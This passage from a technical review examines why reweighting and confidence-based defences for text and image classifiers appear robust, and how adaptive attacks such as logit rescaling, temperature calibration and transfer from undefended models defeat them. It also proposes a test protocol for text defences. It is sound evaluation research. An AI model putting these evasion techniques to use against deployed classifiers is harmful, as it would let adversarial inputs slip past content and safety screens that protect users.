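Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma^*$ is the largest achievable margin, and $p^*$ describes how much each example helps define the maximum-margin boundary. The weights $w$ appear only in the numerator, so they change how fast the classifier approaches that boundary but not which boundary it reaches. Training is fastest when $w$ resembles $p^*$, which gives most weight to the examples nearest the boundary.

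Xu, Ye and Ruan showed that when a neural network separates its training data, the size of its margin tends to the same maximum as regularisation approaches zero, whatever the example weights. Their proof does not cover networks with bias terms, such as BERT. Example weights do affect the final position of a linear classifier's boundary when no linear boundary can separate the classes.

### Weights that change during training

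Fixed weights are a poor model of WETAR, which recomputes them for every batch. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the argument to any method that assigns weights at each step and then lowers the weighted loss. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training with equal weights. Their results have different conditions:

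| Model and loss | Condition on the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared loss | Any weights that bring the training loss to zero | Same parameters as ordinary training |
| Very wide network, squared loss | Weights settle at positive constants | Almost the same outputs, with a gap that vanishes as width grows |
| Linear, logistic loss | Weights stay above a positive minimum, the loss reaches zero and the parameters settle on a direction | Maximum-margin boundary |
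| Very wide network, logistic loss with L2 regularisation | Weights settle at positive constants and the training loss stays very small | Same answers as a maximum-margin classifier, except near its boundary |

All four also require that the training examples, or their gradients in a network, are linearly independent, so that none is a linear combination of the others. In the linear case with squared loss, every update is a weighted sum of the example vectors, so the parameters can move only in directions that the examples span. Only one reachable setting of the parameters fits all the labels, so every weighting that fits them all produces the same parameters.

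Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six handwritten digits. Ordinary training, training with fixed example weights and a method that favoured the worse-performing class all produced the same parameters, even with a mild L2 penalty. A penalty 100 times stronger made the three results differ, but the training loss no longer reached zero. They conclude that regularisation preserves the effect of example weights only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

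They also describe ways around the problem. One is to use more data or a better starting point, either of which can change the final classifier. Another is to use a loss that falls more slowly. If the loss in the two-text example fell in proportion to $1/m$ for large scores, the boundary would settle at about −0.37, because the weights would then determine the ratio of the two scores instead of their difference.

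### Weights chosen to be as harmful as possible

A separate objection applies to distributionally robust optimisation, which trains against the worst mix of examples, and it does not depend on fitting the training data perfectly. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied an adversary that may reweight examples freely within a limit on an f-divergence, a family of distances between distributions. They proved three results:

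1. If the loss simply counts errors, the classifier with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, unless the worst case has already reached 100%. For example, if the adversary may move 30% of the weight, it moves it all onto misclassified examples. An error rate of 10% becomes 40%, and 6% becomes 36%, so the ranking is unchanged.
2. With cross-entropy and similar losses, unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, robust training has a solution that gives the same answers as the best classifier for the original distribution.
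3. With limited data and a two-class model of any differentiable kind, a solution of robust training is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. "Solution" here means a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be the global minimum.

The second result compares answers only on texts from the original distribution. Two classifiers could agree on all of these and still respond differently to the unusual wording an attacker inserts. Zhai and colleagues' result for wide networks with squared loss is stronger here because it covers inputs far from the training data.

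Hu, Niu and colleagues argue that unrestricted robust training fails to help because the adversary can weight every example separately, so they restrict it to weighting whole groups. On a census dataset, the error under the worst change in class proportions was 30.4% with ordinary training, 30.4% with unrestricted robust training and 19.1% with group weights. Group weights raised the error without such a change from 15.3% to 18.7%.

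Experiments with BERT partly support this explanation. Michel and colleagues trained it to detect abusive tweets and measured accuracy on the worst-served group of texts, defined by dialect and label. Ordinary training reached 19.6%, and three methods that weighted examples by their loss did worse, at 11.2% to 17.5%. When a second network chose the weights, accuracy on that group rose to 53.5%, while average accuracy fell from 81.6% to 76.6%. This does not contradict the theorems about long training, because they used validation data to choose which epoch's model to keep. It shows that weights can matter a great deal in a classifier that developers would use, at least when the groups at risk are already in the training data. On their biased version of SST-2, one of the loss-based methods also helped, raising worst-group accuracy from 2.2% to 28.1%.

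### Which defences escape the theorems

None of the theorems about long training strictly applies to the defences as originally run, because BERT is neither linear nor infinitely wide and fine-tuning stops early. But the effect of the example weights faded in BERT too, so its architecture does little to prevent this. It matters more whether a defence removes one of the conditions that cause the fading.

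The theorems do not cover flooding when the floor is high enough to take effect, because the floor stops the average loss from approaching zero and so stops the scores from growing without limit. The theorems also exclude the negative weights that flooding uses when the loss is below the floor. But this does not explain why flooding would make a classifier robust, since it weights all the texts in a batch equally. In the two-text example with equal weights, the boundary stays at 0 with or without a floor. Flooding may be most relevant here as an addition to reweighting, because a floor on the loss could stop the effect of unequal weights from fading.

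Zheng and colleagues' label smoothing can still matter after a network fits all its training data, for a similar reason. With a target probability of 60%, the loss is lowest when the two logits differ by only 0.41, so training does not keep increasing the scores of the smoothed texts. Their pruning can also still matter, because it removes texts altogether.

The theorems for classification may not apply to WETAR, because they require every weight to stay positive in the long run and many of WETAR's weights are exactly zero at any given step. If the same texts kept a weight of zero, WETAR would in effect delete them, and the final boundary could move. But a text with zero weight in one step can return in the next, and if every text returns often enough, the usual argument may still hold on average. Xu and colleagues found that the distribution of weights settled during training, but they left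 texts with zero weight out of their plots and do not report whether the same texts stayed at zero.

Changing the weights throughout training does not by itself guarantee that they affect the classifier that training eventually reaches. WETAR tends to give more weight to uncertain texts near the other class, and Xu, Ye and Ruan expect such weights to speed up progress towards the maximum-margin boundary. WETAR may therefore reach in ten epochs a classifier that ordinary training would approach much later. If so, its advantage should shrink when both methods run for hundreds of epochs, but no one appears to have published that comparison.

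DSRM is the most exposed of the three. Each weight's distance from one depends on the size of the example's gradient, so all the weights approach one as the network fits the training texts and these gradients shrink towards zero. This meets the condition in Zhai and colleagues' theorems that the weights settle at positive constants. DSRM's original derivation also uses the kind of unrestricted adversary that Hu, Niu and colleagues criticise, although the published algorithm chooses its weights differently.

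Short training probably protects all these defences to some extent. They were trained for ten epochs or fewer, while BERT needed 100 or more on MRPC for the effect of the weights to fade. But the theorems are about the number of training steps, and MRPC is small. One hundred epochs on it cover about 370,000 sentence pairs, while ten epochs of WETAR cover about 600,000 sentences on SST-2 and 80,000 on MR. The effect of WETAR's weights is therefore more likely to have survived on MR than on SST-2. In the MRPC experiment, Byrd and Lipton also used a different optimiser and switched off BERT's usual weight decay, which might have slowed the fading.

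### Weighting in large language models

Developers still weight training data despite these results. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) calls reweighting one of the most prominent tools for improving the training data of large language models. Some of the reported benefits are compatible with the theorems. For example, *DataFlex* (2026) describes a method that gives larger weights to examples with higher losses and improves both convergence and overall performance. Xu, Ye and Ruan would predict the faster convergence.

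*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) multiplies the expected gradient for each query by $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability of answering correctly. A query the model gets right 90% of the time therefore has a quarter of the weight of one it gets right 60% of the time. The weight approaches zero as the model masters the query, so the weights don't have the positive minimum that the theorems require. Other work favours giving easy examples more weight. *DRIVE* (2026), another weighting method, cites a 2025 paper whose title states that this reduces forgetting during fine-tuning.

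Developers can also weight whole kinds of data. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) cut the share of mathematics in one fine-tuning mix for a 70-billion-parameter model from 57.8% to 12.8% and raised safety data from 4.7% to 25.3%. It reported better performance across diverse tasks. When such weights determine which examples the model trains on within a limited budget, they work more like Byrd and Lipton's deletions than like multipliers on the loss, and their effect need not fade.

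## Geometry-aware reweighting for images, and what an adaptive attack is

The best-documented test of a reweighting defence concerns images. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) proposed GAIRAT, which gives more weight to adversarial images whose originals lie near the boundary between classes. It raised accuracy by six or seven points under the attack used in training, but when other researchers changed the attack, it did worse than plain adversarial training. GAIRAT weights adversarial examples, whereas the text defences WETAR and DSRM weight clean ones, so its failure is not direct evidence against them. But nobody appears to have tested them as thoroughly.

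### How GAIRAT chooses its weights

An attacker on images may change every colour value slightly, here by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Adversarial training runs PGD on each training image and then trains on the result. GAIRAT also counts the steps at which the network still classifies the image correctly. With a maximum of $K=10$ steps, this count $\kappa$ is 0 for an image that the network gets wrong before the attack starts, and 10 for one that withstands the attack to the last step. The weight is

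$$\omega = \frac{1+\tanh\bigl(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\bigr)}{2}$$

The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 0, which gives these weights:

| Steps withstood ($\kappa$) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

GAIRAT scales the weights in each batch so that they add up to one, then multiplies the loss on each adversarial image by its weight. An image on which PGD cannot fool the network gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of one that the network already gets wrong. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tried a curve of the same shape with half the slope, which improved robustness less.

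They argue that adversarial training uses up a network's capacity. Networks that fit every clean CIFAR-10 image still made errors on the adversarial versions after 100 epochs. As training continues, more images withstand the attack, and their combined losses outweigh those of the few that the network still needs to learn. The fading that Byrd and Lipton found sets in once a network fits all its training data, so the remaining errors also make it less likely here.

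### The reported gain

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a large image classifier on CIFAR-10 five times with each method and reported the median. The longer attack restarts from five random points and takes 40 steps from each.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 5 × 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, best epoch | 86.9 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| GAIRAT, best epoch | 85.8 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
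| Adversarial training, last epoch | 86.6 | 46.7 | 46.1 |
| GAIRAT, last epoch | 85.5 | 53.8 | 50.3 |

In the table, the longer attack lowered accuracy by 0.7 points or less for plain adversarial training, but by 2.2 points for GAIRAT at the best epoch and 3.4 at the last. The shorter attack therefore missed more adversarial examples for GAIRAT than for plain adversarial training.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report in an appendix that a smaller network's accuracy dropped to around 40% under the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which uses a different objective, both with and without reweighting. They attributed this to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing, and left it for future work.

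They also tested a variant against AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. This variant used 500,000 additional images and trained on C&W examples as well as PGD ones. It reached 59.6%, while the method it was based on reached 59.5%. Its weights only divided each image's adversarial loss between the two attacks, so no image lost nearly all its influence. The result is therefore weak evidence about standard GAIRAT.

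### Multiplying the logits by ten

Hitaj and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT and changed PGD only by multiplying the logits by 10 before the softmax inside the attack. This does not change the class the network predicts. The comparison below uses Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' last-epoch figures for the ordinary attack.

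| Accuracy of GAIRAT (%) | Ordinary logits | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| PGD, 5 × 40 steps | 50.3 | 43.3 |

The two columns come from different training runs, but the original runs had a standard deviation of only about half a point. Plain adversarial training kept 46.7% and 46.1% under the ordinary attack, so GAIRAT's advantage disappeared.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss explains why such a small change can matter. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$ and logits $z_k$,

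$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k \,\nabla_x (z_k - z_y)$$

Each wrong class pulls the image towards itself in proportion to its probability. Multiplying the logits by $\alpha$ replaces $p_k$ with

$$p_k^{(\alpha)} = \frac{e^{\alpha z_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha z_j}}$$

It also multiplies the whole gradient by $\alpha$, but PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so that has no effect.

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 2.0, one wrong class has 1.6 and the other eight have 1.0 each. With ordinary logits, the strongest rival has only 19% of the total pull, so the attack mostly pushes the image towards eight classes that it is unlikely to reach. With $\alpha = 10$, the strongest rival has 98%. C&W considers only the strongest rival, which would explain why it also exposed the weakness. GAIRAT is probably vulnerable because it does little to widen the gaps between logits on images that already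 withstand PGD.

The same rescaling would do little on SST-2 or IMDB, which have two classes. With only one wrong class, rescaling cannot change the direction of the gradient unless the computer has rounded that class's probability to zero. It could matter on AG News, which has four classes.

*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) repeated the test with factors from 0.1 to 100. GAIRAT and MAIL, another method that gives more weight to images near the boundary, tended to lose accuracy as the factor grew. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the paper's own defence more than rescaling did.

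### Re-tests with stronger attacks

Two other groups retrained GAIRAT and attacked it with AutoAttack. In *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, Holtz, Weng and Mishne ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images.

| Accuracy (%) | Adversarial training, PGD | GAIRAT, PGD | Adversarial training, AutoAttack | GAIRAT, AutoAttack |
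|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 51.2 | 56.3 | 48.6 | 32.6 |
| Gao, Liu and colleagues, SVHN | 56.0 | 63.0 | 47.8 | 38.7 |
| Holtz and colleagues, CIFAR-10, large network | 52.0 | 56.8 | 48.0 | 43.4 |
| Holtz and colleagues, CIFAR-10, small network | 45.6 | 55.6 | 42.9 | 40.7 |

GAIRAT's original gain was reproducible, but only against PGD. It won every comparison under that attack, but under AutoAttack it always lost, by 2 to 16 points.

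Gao, Liu and colleagues found that GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the training images a weight below 0.2, and that the images most vulnerable to PGD were often not the ones most vulnerable to C&W. An image that withstands PGD can therefore lose nearly all its weight even though another attack still makes the network misclassify it. Their alternative trains on both attacks and keeps a minimum weight for every image. Under AutoAttack, it removed GAIRAT's drop in accuracy but barely improved on plain adversarial training (48.60% against 48.57% on CIFAR-10).

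One of Holtz and colleagues' baselines is more relevant to WETAR because it applies essentially the same rule to adversarial examples. It weights each adversarial image by how well its gradient agrees with the average gradient on a validation set. The table compares this baseline with equal weighting for two networks and two limits on the change to each colour value.

| Change from equal weights (points) | PGD | AutoAttack |
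|---|---|---|
| Small network, limit of 2/255 | +1.3 | −9.3 |
| Small network, limit of 8/255 | +6.6 | −2.3 |
| Large network, limit of 2/255 | +2.4 | −7.2 |
| Large network, limit of 8/255 | +0.8 | −5.1 |

In all four cases, the rule improved accuracy under PGD but reduced it under AutoAttack. WETAR may behave differently, since it weights clean texts and the attacks on it change words. Still, this result is a bad sign for WETAR, and no other published result comes as close to the test that WETAR is missing.

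Reweighting did better with BiLAW, Holtz and colleagues' own method, which trains a small second network to choose the weights. On the large network with the limit of 8/255, BiLAW improved on equal weights by 5.2 points under PGD and 3.4 under AutoAttack. With 1,000 test images, a difference of three points could be partly chance, but BiLAW did at least as well as equal weights under AutoAttack in all four settings.

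### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several causes of gradient masking. Some defences mask gradients by design, for example by adding a step with no gradient, altering the input at random, or running so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanishes or explodes. In others, training produces a network whose gradients misdirect the attacker's search. A reweighting defence adds nothing to the classifier at test time, so it can mask gradients only through training.

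Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The paper lists warning signs that developers can check for, and most have a natural counterpart for word substitution:

| Warning sign for images | Counterpart for text |
|---|---|
| An attack without gradients beats one with gradients | A label-only attack beats one that uses probabilities |
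| Random changes succeed where the gradient search fails | Random synonym swaps succeed where TextFooler fails |
| Unlimited changes do not reduce accuracy to zero | Some texts keep their label however many words the attacker may replace, with any word allowed |
| A larger limit on changes does not help the attack | Allowing more changed words does not help the attack |

A defence without these signs is not necessarily sound. GAIRAT's gradients were useful once the attacker chose a better objective, and attacks with larger limits might have succeeded more often even before then.

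An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. By 2020 nearly all new image defences had been tested with some form of adaptive attack, but in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences they selected from major conferences. The developers of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

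For the same reason, they do not accept a standard package such as AutoAttack as a substitute. Their position is supported by a later paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), which studied a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network and several resolutions of an image. On CIFAR-10, the defence had an accuracy of 62% under AutoAttack and 11% under an attack built for it.

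### Adapting to weights that exist only in training

WETAR, DSRM and flooding leave the attacker no extra component to target. The finished classifier is an ordinary BERT whose parameters happen to come from an unusual training run. It might seem that an adaptive attack should at least make use of the weighting rule, and Holtz and colleagues tested this on BiLAW. An ordinary attacker looks for the altered image with the highest loss $L$. Their weight-aware attacker instead maximised $\omega L$, where $\omega$ is the weight that BiLAW's second network would give the altered image. The gradient then has two parts:

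$$\nabla(\omega L) = \omega\,\nabla L + L\,\nabla\omega$$

The first part points in the ordinary direction. The second pushes towards images with larger weights, which is not what the attacker wants.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the weights | 56.2 |
| A substitute for the second network | 56.8 |
| The second network itself | 57.3 |

The attack was slightly less effective when it used the weights. This shows only that the weights are the wrong thing to adapt to, though Holtz and colleagues took it as evidence that the method is safe against informed attackers. Judging by its accuracy, the network in this experiment was one that AutoAttack reduced to 52.6%. Changing the search lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas using the weights did not lower it at all.

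An attacker who faces a reweighted classifier can adapt four other things:

- **The objective.** When a defence changes the training loss, Tramèr and colleagues first suspect that ordinary cross-entropy no longer guides the attack well. One defence trained the network to place each image's output near a fixed target for its class. An attack that used the distance to those targets reduced its accuracy to under 0.5%. For text, the attacker could follow the gap between the two highest logits instead of the probability of the correct class.
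- **The search.** If the probabilities point the wrong way, a genetic or label-only search may still find replacements that a greedy one discards.
- **The budget.** One defence changed only the training objective of a group of networks, and its developers had attacked it with ten small steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, using 250 steps cut it to 10%, and running the attack three times cut it to 7%. A different attack on the remaining images brought it to 0%.
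- **The starting model.** The attacker can build adversarial examples on another classifier with better-behaved gradients and submit them to the defended one. Against the multi-resolution defence, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues first attacked a version that averaged its layers' predictions in the ordinary way. This cut accuracy from 54% to 33%, the largest drop from any single change.

### A test for text defences

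These cases suggest a test that any reweighted text classifier should face, together with an undefended classifier under the same conditions.

1. *Several families of attack.* The test should include replacements from a dictionary, from word vectors and from a language model, as well as misspellings and a search that uses the network's gradients. A text should count as correctly classified only if it survives all of them. In Raina and Gales' experiment, four attacks together fooled BERT on many more texts than any one of them did.
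2. *A label-only search.* Misleading probabilities cannot affect it.
3. *Transfer from an undefended model.* The tester fine-tunes the same BERT on the same texts with equal weights, attacks it and submits the altered texts to the defended classifier. The attack should continue until the undefended model is confidently wrong, because texts from TextFooler's usual stopping point transfer poorly.
4. *Accuracy at different query budgets.* An average query count does not tell a reader whether accuracy would keep falling with more queries. The tester should plot the share of texts still classified correctly after, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. A greedy search stops when it runs out of words, so it needs random restarts to use the larger budgets.
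5. *Limits on the change in meaning.* Both classifiers should face the same limits, at more than one level of strictness, and people should check a sample of the successful attacks. TFAdjusted, Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler, is a ready-made option.
6. *Repeated seeds.* At an accuracy of 30%, sampling 1,000 test texts gives a standard error of 1.4 points, before any variation between training runs. The developer should train each model several times and choose settings such as the flood level without using the test set.

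The tester also needs to check the attack. The first version of Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues' evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The evaluation ran the attack in stages and measured each stage's changes from the result of the previous stage instead of from the original image. TextFooler's similarity check has the same flaw. The remedy for images was to save the finished adversarial examples and check them with a separate program, and this would work equally well for text.

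Recent text defences have at least been tested against more than one attack. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used four attacks on four datasets in *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*, and also tested large language models. Their method inserts mask tokens into the training texts and, at test time, masks any words that look suspicious. They report average gains of 1.4 to 12.1 points over existing methods. The masking step is an obvious target for an adaptive attacker, who can choose replacement words that do not look suspicious or try to get important original words masked.

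### Certified bounds

Attacks can reveal weaknesses but cannot show that none remain. A certified defence instead proves that no permitted combination of replacements changes the classifier's answer for a given text. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier gets right and that have such a proof. If the attack and the proof allow the same replacements,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

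Gradient masking can inflate the figure on the right but not the one on the left.

One approach calculates the most that the logits can move. Suppose "positive" leads "negative" by 1.5, and the permitted replacements can lower the first logit by at most 0.6 and raise the second by at most 0.7. The lead can shrink by at most 1.3, so no permitted replacement can change the prediction. If the lead were 1.2, the calculation would not prove the prediction safe, even though there might be no adversarial example. Interval bound propagation calculates these limits by passing ranges of values through each layer of the network. It takes a lot of computation and tends to overestimate how far the logits can move, which makes certified accuracy too low.

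Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit how quickly the output can change. Let $M_{ij}$ be the largest possible slope of output $i$ with respect to input $j$, and let $T_{ijk}$ be the largest possible second derivative. For a change $\delta$ to the word vectors, they prove that

$$|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)| \;\le\; \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

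Training adds penalties on $M$ and $T$ to the usual loss. On Yahoo questions, the method reached a certified accuracy of 90.7%, about 23 percentage points higher than a version that penalised only the slopes.

Since $M$ limits the slope everywhere, the first sum is a valid bound without the second term whenever the allowed inputs include every point between $x$ and $x+\delta$. The second term therefore doesn't tighten the bound, and the improvement probably comes from training a smoother network.

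Certificates cover only a fixed list of word replacements, and Bouri and colleagues note that many methods unrealistically assume the defender knows the attacker's list. If a replacement on the list changes the meaning of the text, the certificate still requires the classifier to give the same answer. Bouri and colleagues' own formulas cover two older kinds of network but not BERT.

Randomised smoothing is easier to apply to a reweighted BERT. The method classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and uses the distribution of answers to prove, with high probability, that the majority answer will not change. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the reweighted classifier alone, and the vote takes many more calls to the classifier.

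## DDi adversarial training: how extreme confidence hid a text classifier's weakness

Very high confidence alone can also cause gradient masking. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tripled a text classifier's accuracy under TextFooler by making its probabilities more extreme, without changing its predicted labels. An adversarial training method called DDi had the same effect by accident. Both gains disappeared when the attacker rescaled the logits.

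### Calibration and temperature

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the texts it classifies with 80% confidence, it should get 80% right. If $\hat{c}$ is the predicted class, $c^*$ the correct one and $p(\hat{c}\,|\,x)$ the classifier's confidence, perfect calibration means

$$P\bigl(\hat{c} = c^* \,\big|\, p(\hat{c}\,|\,x) = p\bigr) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

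Neural networks often fail to meet this standard, usually because they are too confident. Raina, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of film-review sentences that other papers call MR. The model classified 89.0% of the test sentences correctly, but its average confidence was 97.1%.

The standard correction is to divide the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

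$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme, but neither changes the predicted label. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of models that screen text for safety, likewise notes that temperature cannot create or remove a change of label between paraphrases.

With two classes, the probability of "positive" depends only on the gap $d$ between the two logits, since $p = 1/(1+e^{-d/T})$. Suppose an attacker needs three replacements to turn a positive review negative:

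| Version of the review | Logit gap | $T=1$ | $T=10$ | $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 98.2% | 59.9% | 100% |
| One word replaced | 3.0 | 95.3% | 57.4% | 100% |
| Two words replaced | 2.0 | 88.1% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Three words replaced | −0.5 | 37.8% | 48.8% | 0.7% |

The label changes at the third replacement at all three temperatures. At $T=1$ and $T=10$, the attacker can see that the first two replacements helped, but at $T=0.1$ both appear useless. The exact probabilities after these replacements are slightly below 100%, but software normally stores probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which round anything above about 99.999997% to 100%.

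For two classes, this rounding is the only way that temperature can disrupt TextFooler's search. A smaller gap always means a lower probability, so in exact arithmetic the attack would rank words and replacements in the same order at every temperature. But when Raina, Tan and colleagues compared TextFooler's word rankings for the ordinary model and for a copy sharpened with a very low temperature, the average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order. They attribute this to a noisy signal, but the two models had the same logits up to a constant factor, so the noise must come from rounding.

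The classifier's output may still contain the lost information. In the first three rows of the example at $T=0.1$, the probability of "negative" is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, $9 \times 10^{-14}$ and $2 \times 10^{-9}$. A 32-bit number can represent all three, so an attacker can recover the gap by reading the small probability instead of the large one. This would not work against a service that reports probabilities to only two decimal places.

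Some developers use this effect deliberately. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a new random number at every query, so that an attacker cannot tell whether a change in confidence came from the altered input or from the scaling. This can hinder attacks that depend on confidence scores, but it does not remove any adversarial examples and would not affect a label-only attack.

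### How DDi training made a classifier too confident

DDi stands for Danskin's descent direction, a method that Latorre and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2023. Ordinary adversarial training uses one perturbation per example. If several perturbations are equally harmful, an update that lowers the loss on one can raise it on the others, so the worst-case loss may go up.

DDi finds several perturbations and looks for an update that helps with all of them. Let the columns of $G$ be the parameter gradients for $M$ perturbations. DDi chooses non-negative weights $\alpha$ that add up to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible, then moves in the opposite direction:

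$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha} \|G\alpha\|^2, \qquad \gamma = -\frac{G\alpha^*}{\|G\alpha^*\|}$$

For example, take two gradients, $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Their dot product is −2, so a small step against either gradient lowers the loss on its own perturbation but raises the loss on the other. The shortest weighted average is $(0, 1)$, which gives a quarter of the weight to the first gradient and three quarters to the second. The dot product of this average with each gradient is 1, so a small step against the average lowers both losses.

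Raina, Tan and colleagues adapted the method to text by perturbing word vectors, with three perturbations per text and three PGD steps for each. The resulting DeBERTa classifier had an average confidence of 99.97% on clean texts and 99.91% on adversarial ones, compared with 97.1% and 86.0% for the ordinary model. Its accuracy on clean texts was 87.9%, about one point below the ordinary model's.

DDi's extreme confidence came from dividing by $\|G\alpha^*\|$, which gives every update the same length before the learning rate applies. This gradient normalisation is less common than gradient clipping, which shortens a gradient only if it exceeds a set limit. DDi's average confidence on adversarial texts fell to 86.1% when the researchers replaced normalisation with clipping, and to 86.2% when they used neither. Adding normalisation to ordinary training on clean texts raised average confidence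 on adversarial texts to 99.93%, so the perturbations were not responsible.

Normalisation has this effect because it stops updates from shrinking as the probability of the correct class approaches 100%. Suppose a classifier has one adjustable number, the logit gap $d$, which starts at zero. With small steps and a total training time of 20 (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), ordinary gradient descent reaches a gap of 2.9, or a probability of 95%. With normalised gradients, the gap grows at a constant rate and reaches 20, where the probability rounds to exactly 100% when stored as a 32-bit number. The experiments used an optimiser that also rescales updates, so their numbers would differ, but the ablation shows the same effect.

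### Two ways to recover the attack

An attacker can get around the classifier's extreme confidence by searching for adversarial examples on a temperature-scaled copy and submitting them to the original. Changing the temperature does not change the predicted class, so any adversarial example that works on the copy also works on the original.

The simpler way to choose the temperature is to calibrate the copy on clean examples. The attacker collects labelled texts, obtains their logits and finds the temperature that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss:

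$$T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\log p(c_i^*\,|\,x_i; T)$$

Raina, Tan and colleagues did this by gradient descent with up to 5,000 steps, which takes little computation because only one number changes. It requires only ordinary-looking queries, which the operator of an online classifier would struggle to recognise as preparation for an attack.

The other way is to attack the validation texts at different temperatures and choose the one that gives the lowest accuracy. Accuracy under attack was lowest at moderate temperatures and rose towards both extremes, so a standard search for the minimum of a curve needed at most ten rounds. The researchers used DeepWordBug for this search and then tested the chosen temperature with all four of their attacks. This method takes much more computation and requires many similar queries, which an operator could detect.

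The table gives results for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, averaged over three training runs, before and after calibration on clean data.

| Accuracy under attack (%) | TextFooler | After calibration | PWWS | After calibration | DeepWordBug | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| The same model, sharpened | 54.4 | 17.8 | 59.3 | 20.5 | 65.6 | 21.6 |
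| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 47.2 | 18.8 | 53.0 | 21.4 | 59.1 | 21.1 |
| DDi | 56.5 | 18.4 | 61.1 | 23.1 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
| PGD | 19.9 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 58.0 | 17.7 | 64.5 | 25.2 | 67.0 | 25.7 |

Calibration cut DDi's apparent gain under TextFooler from 39 points to less than one. It lowered accuracy only where confidence had been extreme and made almost no difference to ordinary training or to PGD without normalisation, so it does not simply make the attack stronger. The effect was smaller under BAE, where sharpening raised accuracy from 31.4% to 37.7% and calibration brought it back to 31.4%.

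Extreme underconfidence gave much less protection on this dataset. With a very high temperature, the ordinary model's average confidence fell to 50.00007%, but its accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 17.8% to 21.0%. Rounding can explain the difference. Just above 50%, neighbouring 32-bit numbers differ by about 0.000006 percentage points, so about a dozen distinguishable values remain between 50% and the average confidence, which leaves the attacker a coarse signal.

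Calibration on clean data did not work on the underconfident model. Accuracy under TextFooler was 21.9% afterwards, and average confidence stayed at 50%, which suggests that gradient descent barely moved the temperature. The direct search found a better temperature and brought accuracy back down to 17.8%. Platt scaling, another standard calibration method, was unreliable on the overconfident models. DDi's accuracy under TextFooler averaged 38.8% afterwards, with a standard deviation of 32 points between runs.

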